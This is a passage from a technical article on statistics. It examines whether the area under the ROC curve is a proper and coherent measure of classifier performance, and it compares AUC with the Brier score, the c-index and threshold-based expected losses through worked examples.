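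wᵢⱼ = pᵢ(1 − pⱼ)·K and wⱼᵢ = pⱼ(1 − pᵢ)·K, with K = E[1/((1 + R₁)(1 + R₀))].

The same K appears in both because the count of the other cases is the same whichever of the two is positive. Subtracting gives

wᵢⱼ − wⱼᵢ = K·(pᵢ − pⱼ).

K is positive, so it is best to rank the likelier case higher in every pair, just as for U. This argument fails in the four-event example because the outcomes of the other cases depend on which event in the pair happens. If event 1 happens and event 3 does not, event 2 also happens, and there are four pairs of one event that happens and one that does not. If event 3 happens and event 1 does not, there are three such pairs.

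Byrne extends the result to some dependent cases that become independent once an unknown quantity is fixed, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression. AUC is still proper for rankings if every possible value of that quantity puts the cases in the same order. The 100-case example violates this condition, because the feature lowers the chance of a positive in one model and raises it in the other.

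Most work on AUC avoids the problem by treating a classifier as a fixed function of a case's features and the cases as independent draws from one population. The target is then the population AUC, which Byrne calls the theoretical AUC. A sample's AUC is an unbiased estimate of it if the sample contains both classes. Byrne sets the AUC to 1/2 for samples with only one class. With ten cases and a prevalence of 0.4, about 0.6% of samples have only one class, so a theoretical AUC of 0.75 gives an expected sample AUC of 0.748.

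In this setting the true probability of a positive, given the features, has the highest possible theoretical AUC. Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis, in *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, derive how far any other score falls short. Each random pair of cases contributes the difference between their true probabilities if the score puts them in the wrong order, and zero otherwise. The shortfall in AUC is the average contribution divided by 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall probability of a positive. Misordering two cases with nearly the same probability therefore lowers the AUC very little. Suppose half of a population has a 0.6 chance of being positive and the other half has a 0.2 chance, so that π = 0.4. Ranking the groups correctly gives an AUC of 0.71. Ranking them the wrong way round misorders half of all pairs, and each of those contributes 0.4. The shortfall is 0.2/0.48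 = 0.42, and the AUC is 0.29.

The true probabilities give the highest ROC curve as well as the largest area. McIntosh and Pepe showed this in 2002 with the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. For any given FPR, the highest TPR comes from flagging the cases whose features are most common among positives relative to negatives, and those cases have the highest true probabilities.

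*Bipartite Ranking From Multiple Labels* (2025) notes that neither AUC nor the best ranking depends on prevalence. Changing the prevalence multiplies every case's odds by the same factor, so the order of the cases stays the same.

### Using calibration to break the tie

The true probabilities have the highest possible AUC, but so does every increasing transformation of them. Calibration can distinguish the true probabilities from these transformations. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (2012) proves that isotonic regression can recover the true probabilities from a ranking with the highest possible AUC. Isotonic regression replaces each score with an observed frequency and never gives a higher score a lower frequency. The proof applies to the ideal ranking, and with a finite sample both the ranking and the frequencies are estimates.

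Wüthrich (2022) considers only calibrated forecasts in *Model Selection with Gini Indices under Auto-Calibration*. Among these, the true probabilities have a strictly higher Gini coefficient, and therefore AUC, than any other forecast based on the same features. For calibrated forecasts, the Gini coefficient equals the average absolute difference between the forecasts for two random cases, divided by 2π(1 − π), where π is the proportion of positive cases. Any other calibrated forecast averages the true probabilities over groups of cases, which reduces this difference.

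In the population with chances of 0.6 and 0.2, the average gap is 0.2 and the Gini coefficient is 0.42. Forecasting 0.4 for everyone is also calibrated, but the gap and the Gini coefficient are then both zero. Forecasts of 0.06 and 0.02 would have the same Gini coefficient as the true chances, but they are not calibrated and so do not qualify.

Wüthrich writes for insurers, who use the Gini coefficient to choose between pricing models. Insurers need premiums on the right scale, but a model that charges every customer a tenth of the right premium has the same Gini coefficient as one that charges the right premium. Wüthrich advises against choosing models this way unless they are calibrated, and cites Byrne's four-event example as evidence. But the events in that example are dependent, whereas Wüthrich assumes that cases are independent. When cases are independent, an uncalibrated forecast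 can score as well as the true probabilities but no better.

### How much the failure matters

Byrne calls the four-event example "rather contrived" and the 100-case example "admittedly rather extreme". He conjectures that some limit on the dependence between outcomes would be enough to make AUC proper for rankings. Prati and Johari's result does not settle his conjecture, because it places no limit on the dependence.

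The incentive to report a false ranking probably does little harm in practice. If the dependence is weak, the advantage of ranking i above j stays close to K·(pᵢ − pⱼ), so only pairs with nearly equal probabilities can change places. The gains are also small. In the 100-case example, the false ranking raises the expected AUC by 0.008, while chance variation in the outcomes moves the AUC of either ranking by about 0.04, by a rough calculation. To find the false ranking, the forecaster also has to know how the outcomes depend on one another, as well as how likely each one is.

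This failure does not arise when a fixed classifier is tested on unrelated patients. Hoessly notes that clinical prediction models typically treat patients' outcomes as independent, each with its own risk. Van Calster and colleagues rate AUC as semi-proper in that setting, meaning that no other probabilities score better on average than the true ones, though some score equally well. They see no reason to call AUC misleading, and they recommend reporting it with a calibration plot.

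Byrne considers independence an unrealistic assumption about a forecaster's beliefs, since it would mean that the forecaster could learn nothing about the hundredth outcome from the other 99. This problem matters most in contests where one cause affects many outcomes, as when a recession makes thousands of borrowers default. An organizer who wants honest probabilities can use the Brier score, which is strictly proper for each event's probability however the outcomes depend on one another.

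### A perfect score without any information

So far the forecaster has ranked every case before seeing any outcome. Byrne also considers a forecaster who ranks the cases one at a time and learns each outcome before placing the next case. This forecaster can get an AUC of 1 without knowing anything about the cases.

The strategy is to rank each new case below every earlier positive and above every earlier negative. A case that turns out positive is then above all the negatives, and one that turns out negative is below all the positives, so the two classes stay perfectly separated, with room between them for the next case.

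Suppose a forecaster gives four cases probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.45 and 0.42, and only the first and third turn out positive. Both positives have higher probabilities than either negative, so the AUC is 1. The Brier score is 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 for giving every case 0.5.

The loophole is more serious than the four-event example because it guarantees the top score for any sequence of outcomes, while the example only improves the expected score. It also works for U. Byrne concludes that measures of this kind are essentially useless in the sequential setting, and adds that the problem remains if the forecaster submits a formula and may change it after each outcome.

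A lender who keeps adjusting a model and pools scores from different months is in a similar position, because later scores can reflect earlier outcomes. One safeguard is to compute a separate AUC for each batch of cases that the model scored before any outcome in the batch was known.

### Survival times and the c-index

Doctors often want to know the risk that a patient will die or relapse within a fixed period, such as five years. Many studies grade such predictions with the concordance index, or c-index, which measures how often the patient with the higher predicted risk in a pair has the event first. The name is confusing because "c statistic" is another name for AUC when outcomes are simply positive or negative.

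*The c-index is not proper for the evaluation of t-year predicted risks* (Blanche, Kattan and Gerds, 2018) shows that a wrong model can have a higher c-index than the true risks. In its example, a marker does not affect whether the event happens by time 1, and every patient's risk is 63%. The marker does affect when the event happens. It tends to come very early or very late for patients with low values, and close to time 1 for patients with high values. In a pair with one patient of each kind, the patient with the low value therefore usually has the event first.

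The true risks are all equal, so every pair is a tie and their c-index is 50%. A Cox model, the standard regression for survival times, is wrong here because it assumes that the marker multiplies the rate of events by the same factor at all times. It still gets a c-index of 61.9%, because it picks up the order of the events from the marker. If follow-up ends at time 1, ranking by the marker still scores higher than the true risks, with a c-index of 67.9%.

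The cause is different from the one in Byrne's examples. The forecast concerns whether the event happens by a certain time, but the c-index measures how well forecasts match the order in which events happen. If the patients with the higher event rate at one time also have the higher rate at all other times, the true risks have the best possible c-index. Blanche and colleagues stress that nobody can fully check this condition on real data, and that it may well fail over long follow-up, when the effect of a marker often changes.

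They recommend instead an AUC for the chosen time t, which compares patients who have had the event by t with patients who have not. The true risks always give the highest value of this AUC. In the example, the Cox model and the true risks both have an AUC of 50%, which is correct because the marker carries no information about the risk at time 1.

The choice between the c-index and the AUC at a fixed time can change the conclusion on real data too. Blanche and colleagues used blood clotting time to predict death or a transplant in patients with liver disease. The eight-year AUC was close to 50%, so clotting time did not help predict who would die or have a transplant within eight years, but the c-index suggested that it did. They still consider the c-index useful when the aim is to predict the order of events rather than the risk over a fixed period.

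## Finding the error costs the area assumes

In 2009, Hand examined whether AUC could show which classifier leads to decisions with lower error costs, even if it does not reward truthful probabilities. He rewrote the area as an average loss from errors and found that this average implies a different set of error costs for each classifier. He concluded that AUC is incoherent as a measure of classification performance.

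### Averaging the loss over uncertain costs

Researchers who evaluate a classifier often don't know the costs of its errors in use. *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2021) gives the examples of a clinic, where the harm of a missed diagnosis depends on the treatments available, and a lender, whose acceptable risk depends on interest rates. Users usually know something about these costs, though. A bank may be sure that approving a fraudulent payment is worse than blocking a legitimate one, which puts c above 0.5.

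Hand describes this partial knowledge with a probability distribution over c. For each possible c, the user picks the threshold with the lowest expected loss. Averaging these minimum losses over the distribution gives a measure of the classifier's performance.

Suppose someone choosing between classifiers A and B thinks that c is either 0.2 or 0.9, with equal probability. With A, the best choice is to flag the top two cases at c = 0.2 and the top seven at c = 0.9. The losses, found earlier, are 0.04 and 0.03, which average 0.035. With B, the best choice is to flag no cases at c = 0.2, for a loss of 0.08, and the top seven at c = 0.9, for a loss of 0.03. These average 0.055, so this person should choose A.

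With classifier A, the user is equally likely to need the threshold below the second case or the one below the seventh. For a given classifier, a distribution over costs therefore determines a distribution over thresholds. That distribution depends on the classifier, since the same two costs lead to different thresholds with B.

### How the area comes out of the average

Suppose the scores are continuous, and let f₊(t) and f₋(t) be the densities of positive and negative cases at score t. If the user raises the threshold slightly from t, the classifier stops flagging the cases that score there. The extra missed positives add to the loss in proportion to c·π·f₊(t), and the avoided false alarms reduce it in proportion to (1 − c)·(1 − π)·f₋(t). At the best threshold these amounts are equal:

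c·π·f₊(t) = (1 − c)·(1 − π)·f₋(t).

Solving for c gives the cost proportion for which t is the best threshold:

c(t) = (1 − π)·f₋(t) / f(t), where f(t) = π·f₊(t) + (1 − π)·f₋(t).

Here f is the density of the scores of all cases, positive and negative together, which Hand calls the mixture distribution. The fraction is the probability that a case with score t is negative, so this is the rule "flag at 1 − c" in another form.

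Hand then takes f itself as the distribution over thresholds. This amounts to drawing a case at random and considering a user whose best threshold is that case's score. The expected minimum loss is

L = ∫ [c(t)·π·(1 − TPR(t)) + (1 − c(t))·(1 − π)·FPR(t)]·f(t) dt.

From the formula for c(t), c(t)·f(t) equals (1 − π)·f₋(t), and (1 − c(t))·f(t) equals π·f₊(t). Substituting these gives

L = π(1 − π) ∫ [(1 − TPR(t))·f₋(t) + FPR(t)·f₊(t)] dt.

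Integrating (1 − TPR)·f₋ gives the chance that a random positive scores below a random negative, which is 1 − AUC. Integrating FPR·f₊ gives the chance that a random negative scores above a random positive, which is the same thing. So

L = 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC).

*A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance* (Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri, 2011) has a 4 instead of the 2 because it doubles the loss.

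At a given prevalence, a higher AUC therefore means a lower expected minimum loss. This does not by itself justify using AUC to compare classifiers, because f is the classifier's own distribution of scores. A different classifier has a different f, and its thresholds correspond to different costs.

### The weights for a calibrated classifier

The implied costs are easiest to see when the scores are calibrated probabilities. A case with score t then has probability 1 − t of being negative, so c(t) = 1 − t. The weight on each c is the share of cases that score 1 − c. Hand and Anagnostopoulos derive the identity this way in their *Notes*.

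In the earlier example, half the people have a 0.6 chance of being positive and the other half a 0.2 chance. A classifier that reports these chances has an AUC of 0.71. Its implied distribution puts half the weight on c = 0.4 and half on c = 0.8, and its expected minimum loss is 0.14. A classifier that gives everyone 0.4 has an AUC of 0.5. Its implied distribution puts all the weight on c = 0.6, and its expected minimum loss is 0.24. The implied distribution therefore differs between the two classifiers, even though the people and the disease are the same.

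The weighted average of c is 1 − π for every classifier, because that is the average probability of being negative however it sorts the cases. Classifiers differ in how far the weights spread around this average. When positives are rare, 1 − π is close to 1, so AUC gives heavy weight to costs at which a missed positive is far worse than a false alarm.

In *Evaluating diagnostic tests*, Hand fits logistic regression models that predict osteoporosis from a questionnaire, using data on 846 women, 65 of whom had the disease. For one model, with an AUC of 0.694, the most common score is the best threshold for a user who considers a missed case about 55 times as serious as a false alarm. For another, with an AUC of 0.645, the figure is about 28. Hand thinks a doctor might well choose to give missed cases more weight, but he objects that the amount of extra weight depends on the model.

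### A ruler that changes with the person

Hand compares ranking classifiers by the area to measuring one person's height in inches and another's in centimetres, then deciding who is taller by comparing the numbers. He also describes rulers whose units depend on the height of the person measured. This second comparison is closer to the problem, because inches convert to centimetres by a fixed factor of 2.54, but no single factor converts a loss averaged over one set of costs into a loss averaged over another.

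In one of Hand's examples, two different ROC curves both have an AUC of 0.75. One implies a probability of about 0.7 that the two kinds of error are equally serious, and the other implies that this is impossible. A user who compares the two areas as average losses has to hold both beliefs at once. Hand argues that the seriousness of a misdiagnosis can't depend on the choice of diagnostic test, since doctors could then relieve suffering by switching tests. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) repeats the objection and adds that developers train models to predict outcomes, so a model's scores carry no information about how bad it is to miss a cancer or to release a guilty person.

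To compare classifiers on the same terms, one has to fix the distribution of the cost c, as Hand does in his alternative to AUC, the H measure. Hand and Robert Till pointed out in 2001 that AUC weights thresholds by the mixture distribution, and in 2005 Hand suggested fixing the distribution of scores in advance. That does not solve the problem, because a score of 0.3 from one classifier can correspond to a different probability, and so to a different cost, than a score of 0.3 from another.

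### The costs behind A and B

The derivation assumes a smooth, concave ROC curve, one that never gets steeper from left to right. The curves of A and B are staircases. Hand replaces such curves with their convex hull, the smallest concave curve on or above the ROC curve. The corners of the hull are the thresholds that are best for some cost, and a user who minimizes the loss needs no others. For A, these thresholds flag none, two, seven or all ten of the cases.

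The hull is a straight line between neighbouring corners. A user can reach any point on that line by choosing at random between the two corners' thresholds, which amounts to treating the cases between them as tied. A's hull is the ROC curve of A with its third to seventh cases tied, and the area under it is 0.875. B's hull is the ROC curve of B with its first four cases tied in one group and its next three in another, and the area under it is 0.854.

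Each line on the hull corresponds to a single c, at which the thresholds at its two ends have the same loss. This c is the proportion of negatives among the cases between the two thresholds, and its weight is the proportion of all cases that lie there:

| Classifier | Cases on the line | Weight | c | Minimum loss at c | Weight × loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | P P | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | N N N P P | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
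| A | N N N | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | N P P P | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| B | N N P | 0.3 | 2/3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| B | N N N | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted losses add up to 0.06 for A and 0.07 for B. Using the areas under the hulls, the formula gives the same results, 0.48 × 0.125 for A and 0.48 × 0.146 for B.

Half of A's weight falls on c = 0 and c = 1. At these values one kind of error carries no loss, so a user can avoid all loss with any classifier by flagging nobody or everybody. A's average loss comes only from c = 0.6, and B's comes only from c = 0.25 and c = 2/3. Hand also objects that nobody's beliefs about costs are concentrated on a few isolated values. This concentration is partly an effect of small samples, since a smooth ROC curve gives a smooth distribution. But the distributions still differ between classifiers, however large the sample is.

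Which classifier has the lower average loss depends on the weights. At A's weights, B's average loss is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, compared with 0.06 for A. At B's weights, A's average loss is 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.05, compared with 0.07 for B.

This happens because the weights fall on the costs at which a classifier's best threshold changes. For any fixed threshold, the loss is a straight line in c whose slope is π minus the share of cases flagged. As c rises, the minimum loss follows one of these lines until another threshold gives a lower loss, and then bends downwards. The slope falls there by the increase in the share flagged, which is also the weight on that c. At c = 0.25, B's best choice changes from flagging nobody to flagging four cases, and its loss is 0.10. At the same c, A's best choice is to flag the top two cases, and its loss is 0.05.

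When both classifiers are compared at the same c, A has the lower loss for c between 0 and 0.5, B has the lower loss between 0.5 and 2/3, and their losses are equal from 2/3 upwards. A user who thinks a missed positive is worse than a false alarm, but less than twice as bad, should choose B, even though A ranks first by hull area.

### What the identity holds for

Both classifiers have an unadjusted AUC of 0.75. Putting this into the formula gives 0.12, which is not the expected minimum loss of either. Flach and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, Hand's result relates the expected minimum loss to the area under the convex hull. The hull and the ROC curve coincide if the curve is concave, meaning that the probability of being positive never falls as the score rises. Hand says the incoherence does not depend on the shape of the curve, and the example supports this, since the implied costs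 of A and B differ even after the adjustment.

The hull of a small sample also overstates the classifier's performance, because the thresholds at its corners are best for the ten cases whose outcomes are known and may not be best for the next ten.

When the ROC curve is not concave, the ordinary AUC can change without changing the loss of a user who sets the best threshold. Swapping the fifth and sixth cases in A, a negative and a positive, raises its AUC from 0.75 to 0.79. The hull stays the same, so the minimum loss is unchanged at every c.

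Hilden (1991), in *The Area under the ROC Curve and Its Competitors*, had already called AUC an inconsistent criterion because tests with indistinguishable clinical impact can have different areas. He proposed measures that start from an agreed measure of regret, the loss due to uncertainty about the diagnosis, and can be calculated from the shape of the ROC curve. Hand (2009) described the deficiency as apparently new. Hand and Anagnostopoulos later credited Hilden with noting it earlier and explained that they had not known of his work in 2009.

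### The premises behind the charge

The identity is a mathematical fact, but calling AUC incoherent requires two further premises. One is that the costs of errors depend on the problem and not on the classifier. Hand allows different people to have different beliefs about c, so this premise is consistent with clinicians putting the threshold for ovarian surgery anywhere between 5% and 40%. He only rules out the same person's beliefs changing with the classifier.

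The cost of an error could still depend on the classifier in some situations. If a follow-up clinic has few appointments, each additional false alarm may delay more patients than the last, so the cost of a false alarm depends on how many the classifier produces. Hand and Anagnostopoulos mention costs that do not add up among the complications they leave aside. For most diagnoses and loans, though, it is hard to dispute that the cost is independent of the classifier, because a missed cancer harms the patient equally whichever model was used.

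The other premise, that users set the best threshold for their costs, matters more to the argument because it links each threshold to a cost. Hand and Anagnostopoulos state it in the *Notes*, where they call comparisons by AUC unreasonable "at least if the threshold is chosen to minimise loss". Flach and colleagues reject it. They let users choose thresholds in another way and derive a link between AUC and expected loss in which the cost distribution is the same for every classifier.

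### Why Hand puts cost before specificity

AUC averages TPR with equal weight on every FPR, whichever classifier it measures. The weights differ between classifiers only when AUC is treated as an average over cost thresholds. Baranovski (2026) distinguishes these ranking and cost interpretations in *One Curve, Different Weights*. He also shows that AUC is ½ plus the average of TPR − FPR over users when the share of the population each user flags is drawn uniformly at random. This average is 0.25 for both A and B.

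Hand accepts that one can fix either the distribution of specificity or the distribution of costs. Except in special, artificial cases, the other distribution then varies between classifiers. He fixes the distribution of costs because he thinks costs are a fundamental part of the problem, while the user chooses specificity.

Two invented tests support this. Test T1 can run at a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, or at 0.85 and 0.10. Test T2 can also run at 0.80 and 0.90, or at 0.95 and 0.89. A researcher who fixes sensitivity at 0.80 finds the tests equally good. But a doctor using T2 would have little reason to stay at 0.80, because giving up one percentage point of specificity would find 95% of the cases instead of 80%. With T1, staying at 0.80 is sensible, because raising sensitivity to 0.85 would misclassify 90% of healthy patients. The best sensitivity depends on the trade-offs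 each test offers, so fixing it before seeing the test is arbitrary.

The same objection applies to a distribution of sensitivities or specificities. Users can have beliefs about the relative cost of errors before they see any test, but Hand argues that there is no "true" sensitivity to have beliefs about, only a decision about how to use the test. He makes an exception for screening programmes whose capacity fixes how many people they can treat.

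A user can accept this priority and still doubt that AUC's fixed distribution is harmless. AUC gives a specificity of 0.05 the same weight as one of 0.95, and Hand thinks such a uniform distribution is unlikely to suit any real problem. Those who defend AUC as an average TPR therefore still have to justify weighting all specificities equally.

### The same complaint without costs

The same complaint applies even to someone who refuses to put costs on errors. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure*, reach it through accuracy, the share of cases a classifier gets right. They thought the matter important because they estimated that more than 6,000 papers a year were using AUC to measure classification performance.

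The accuracy at threshold t is π·TPR(t) + (1 − π)·(1 − FPR(t)). Suppose again that t is the score of a random case. If that case is positive, the average TPR is ½, because a random positive is as likely to score above another positive as below it, and the average of 1 − FPR is the AUC. If the case is negative, the average TPR is the AUC, and the average of 1 − FPR is ½. Combining these gives

average accuracy = π²/2 + (1 − π)²/2 + 2π(1 − π)·AUC.

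For A and B, this is 0.08 + 0.18 + 0.36 = 0.62. The calculation doesn't need the hull because it doesn't assume that anyone chooses the best threshold.

The distribution over thresholds is again the classifier's own distribution of scores. Hand and Anagnostopoulos first convert the scores to probabilities, so that a threshold of 0.9 means the same for every classifier, namely acting when the chance of a positive exceeds 90%. In the population with chances of 0.6 and 0.2, averaging accuracy this way assumes that the user of the informative classifier sets the threshold at 0.6 half the time and at 0.2 the other half, while the user of the uninformative one always sets it at 0.4. Hand and Anagnostopoulos call such a difference irrational, because the probability at which someone should act depends on the problem, not on the method used to estimate it.

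They conclude that the incoherence is a fundamental property of the area and does not come from the cost-based interpretation. This goes a little too far. Their argument treats the probability threshold, instead of the costs, as part of the problem, but the usual reason for choosing a threshold other than 0.5 is that one error costs more than the other. A user who cares only about accuracy would always use 0.5. The average therefore applies a measure that counts all errors equally at thresholds that make sense only when the costs are unequal.

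The 2013 argument still extends the earlier one, because it assumes only that users act at a probability fixed independently of the classifier, not that they minimize a loss. It applies even to users who take their threshold probability from a guideline or a law and have never thought about the costs behind it. Hand and Anagnostopoulos agree that the complaint does not apply when an outside constraint, such as a limited budget for investigating fraud, fixes the share of cases to flag.

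## Checking how the threshold will be set in use

Hand links AUC to average loss by assuming that users find the best threshold for every cost. Flach and colleagues consider this too optimistic. Many users have never heard of ROC curves or convex hulls, and even an expert can only find the threshold that was best for past cases, which may not be best for new ones. They instead assume a user who sets the threshold without looking at costs, which lets them link AUC to expected loss with the same costs for every classifier.

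### A threshold at a random case

The user in their argument picks one case at random and uses its score as the threshold. The cost proportion c is independent of this choice and equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. We can therefore replace c in the loss formula with its average, 1/2, so missed positives and false alarms count equally. The losses below are doubled, which makes this user's expected loss the ordinary error rate averaged over thresholds.

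Ten cases allow eleven cut-offs, from flagging nobody to flagging everybody. Classifiers A and B make these numbers of errors:

| Cases flagged | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors of A | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 43 |
| Errors of B | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 43 |

A makes fewer errors when the user flags one or two cases, and B makes fewer when the user flags four or five. These differences cancel, so both classifiers make 43 errors in 110 decisions, or 0.391 errors per case.

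The totals agree because the AUCs do. In a large population,

expected loss = π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUC) + 1/2.

This loss is one minus the average accuracy that Hand and Anagnostopoulos derived. For A and B it is 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. In a sample of n cases, the 0.12 is multiplied by n/(n + 1), because the two extreme cut-offs, where the ranking makes no difference, each count as much as any other. For ten cases the loss is 0.5 − (10/11) × 0.12 = 0.391.

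When scores are tied, the number of errors can depend on whether the user flags cases at the drawn score. In the three-grade version of A and B, a user who flags every case at or above the drawn score makes 43 errors over the eleven cut-offs, while one who flags only the cases above it makes 39. Flach and colleagues average the two, because either rule alone favours one of the classes. The resulting error rate, 41/110, is what the formula gives for the graded AUC of 19/24.

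A user who sets the threshold this way does badly even with an excellent classifier. A perfect ranking of the ten cases has an average loss of 31/110, or 0.28, because only one of the eleven cut-offs separates the positives from the negatives. The worst possible ranking has an average loss of 0.72. Flach and colleagues point out that setting the threshold this way halves the influence of AUC on the loss, compared with Hand's formula.

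Hand and Anagnostopoulos called the same average incoherent, though the algebra is not in dispute. If the threshold is set at the score of a randomly drawn case, every flagged share of the population is equally likely, whichever classifier is used. But the probability of a positive at which the user acts still varies between classifiers. AUC is therefore a coherent average for users who decide how many cases to flag, but not for users who decide how likely a positive must be before they act.

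Real users miss the best threshold, as Flach and colleagues argue, but they don't choose one at random. A bank that worries more about missing fraud than about annoying its customers will lower its threshold, perhaps too far or not far enough. Its loss will be between the ideal user's and the random user's, and probably nearer the ideal user's.

### The measure that fits each method

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues extend the argument to other threshold choice methods. They argue that a model that only produces scores has no expected loss until someone specifies how the scores will be turned into decisions. They keep every c equally likely and find that each threshold choice method leads to a familiar measure.

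The simplest method is a fixed threshold, such as the 0.5 that many programs use by default. The user ignores c, so the expected loss is the error rate at that threshold. Accuracy can therefore be a reasonable measure even when costs vary, provided that the user will not adjust the threshold to them.

Another user, who also knows nothing about c, treats the scores as probabilities and draws the threshold at random between 0 and 1. If a positive has a stated probability of 0.3, this user misses it whenever the threshold is above 0.3, which happens 70% of the time. A negative with the same stated probability becomes a false alarm the other 30% of the time. The expected loss is therefore the mean absolute error, the average distance between the stated probability and the outcome.

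A user who knows c when the time comes, and trusts the stated probabilities, flags at 1 − c. Take a positive case with stated probability p. The user misses it when c is below 1 − p, and each miss costs 2c on the doubled scale. Averaged over c, this comes to

∫₀^(1−p) 2c dc = (1 − p)².

The user wrongly flags a negative case when c is 1 − p or more, losing 2(1 − c). This loss averages p² over all values of c. The Brier score gives the same penalties, so it is the average loss of someone who treats the probabilities as accurate and could face any value of c. The meteorologist Allan Murphy found nearly the same relation in 1966. His formula has an extra constant because he assumed that protecting against bad weather costs the same whether or not it arrives.

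Users can also choose what share of cases to flag and ignore the size of the scores. If they choose the share at random, the formula for the random case gives the expected loss. If they set the share equal to c, the expected loss is also linear in AUC, but the formula has 1/3 in place of 1/2.

When the threshold is the best one for every c, the expected loss equals the refinement loss, computed on the convex hull of the ROC curve. The refinement loss is the part of the Brier score that would remain if the scores were perfectly calibrated.

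Suppose that A and B give their ten cases the probabilities used earlier for A, from 0.9 for the top case down to 0.05 for the last. The expected losses are then these:

| How the user sets the threshold | Matching measure | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | Error rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| At random between 0 and 1 | Mean absolute error | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| At 1 − c | Brier score | 0.20 | 0.22 |
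| To flag a random share | AUC | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| To flag a share equal to c | AUC | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| At the best point for c | Refinement loss | 0.12 | 0.14 |

B makes half as many errors as A at a threshold of 0.5, but A has the lower loss under three other methods, and the two methods based on shares do not distinguish between them. For a user who trusts A's probabilities, knowing c lowers the expected loss from 0.36 to 0.20.

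If the probabilities are perfectly calibrated, flagging at 1 − c is the best rule, so the Brier score equals the refinement loss. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues show that the mean absolute error is then exactly twice the Brier score. For A, calibration on the hull replaces the ten probabilities with 1 for the top two cases, 0.4 for the next five and 0 for the rest, which gives a Brier score of 0.12 and a mean absolute error of 0.24. The same ten cases were used for calibration and testing, so the figures would almost certainly be worse on new cases.

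### Flagging a share equal to the cost proportion

The formula with 1/3 takes only a few steps. Suppose the user flags a share c of the population, so that π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR = c. The loss at c is

2c·π·(1 − TPR) + 2(1 − c)·(1 − π)·FPR.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms with −2c gives

2c·π − 2c·[π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR] + 2(1 − π)·FPR.

The square bracket is the flagged share, which is c, so the loss is 2c·π − 2c² + 2(1 − π)·FPR. When every c is equally likely, the first term averages π and the second averages 2/3. The flagged share is then also equally likely to take any value, which puts the threshold at a random case. If that case is positive, the average FPR is 1 − AUC, and if it is negative, the average FPR is 1/2. The expected loss is therefore

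π − 2/3 + 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUC) + (1 − π)² = π(1 − π)(1 − 2·AUC) + 1/3.

*Technical Note* (2011) obtains an equivalent formula by plotting the loss of this user against c and taking the area under the plot.

The result is 1/6 lower than the loss from flagging a random share, whatever the AUC. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues take this as evidence that the method is better, and regard the formula as a vindication of AUC. But almost any sensible rule would beat choosing the flagged share at random.

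They also show that the method is equivalent to spreading the scores evenly between 0 and 1, in the same order, and setting the threshold at 1 − c, which flags a share c of the cases. The Brier score of the evenly spread scores equals the loss given by the formula, apart from a small gap that disappears in large samples. If the ten cases get 0.95, 0.85 and so on down to 0.05, both A and B have a Brier score of 0.2125, against 0.2133 from the formula. In this sense, AUC is the Brier score of a forecaster who states percentile ranks as if they were probabilities.

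Percentile ranks average one half, so the method performs very poorly when positives are rare. Suppose that 1% of a population has a disease and that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, so c = 0.9. The user flags 90% of the population. Even if the ranking is perfect, 89% of the population are false alarms, and the loss is 2 × 0.1 × 0.89 = 0.178. Flagging nobody would give a loss of 2 × 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.018. Averaged over all values of c, the loss is 0.333 with a random ranking, 0.323 with a perfect one, and 0.01 if nobody is flagged. The formula is correct here too, but nobody with these losses would follow the method, and the quality of the ranking would hardly matter to anyone who did.

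A second version of the method avoids this. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues combine costs and prevalence in a single number, the skew:

z = c·π / [c·π + (1 − c)(1 − π)].

With a prevalence of 1% and c = 0.9, the skew z is 0.083. The user flags that share of an imaginary population with equal numbers of positives and negatives. A perfect ranking finds one positive in six and raises no false alarms, which is a little better than flagging nobody. If every skew is equally likely, the expected loss is (1 − 2·AUC)/4 + 1/3, the earlier formula with π set to 1/2, so AUC has the same effect on expected loss at every prevalence. But Flores and colleagues object that an average over skews has no clear meaning, because it covers combinations of cost and prevalence that nobody has specified.

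### Naive Bayes against a decision tree

The example that opens the paper by Hernández-Orallo and colleagues shows how much depends on the method. They trained a naive Bayes model and a decision tree on the same data and tested both on a separate set. Naive Bayes had the better AUC, 0.79 against 0.67. The tree had the better Brier score, 0.24 against 0.33. The expected losses, with every c equally likely, were these:

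| How the user sets the threshold | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Always at 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| At 1 − c | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| To flag a share equal to c | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| At the best point for c | 0.095 | 0.209 |

(The loss in the second row should equal the Brier score. For the tree the paper prints 0.24 in one place and 0.231 in the other.)

The tree is the better choice if the scores will be used as probabilities, and naive Bayes is better if only their order will be used. At a threshold of 0.5, naive Bayes does worse than a coin toss. The losses and AUCs together imply that the two classes were about equally common, so someone with no other information would forecast about 0.5 for every case and get a Brier score of about 0.25. The naive Bayes probabilities scored worse than that, although they ranked the cases well, which is the pattern Elkan described for this kind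 of model.

Neither AUC nor the Brier score alone leads to the lowest achievable loss. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare the two models under each of the first three methods in the table and choose naive Bayes with a flagged share equal to c, which gives a loss of 0.188. They treat the 0.095 in the last row as an unrealistic bound, because reaching it requires knowing in advance the best thresholds on the test data.

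Their advice depends on what the user will know, and when:

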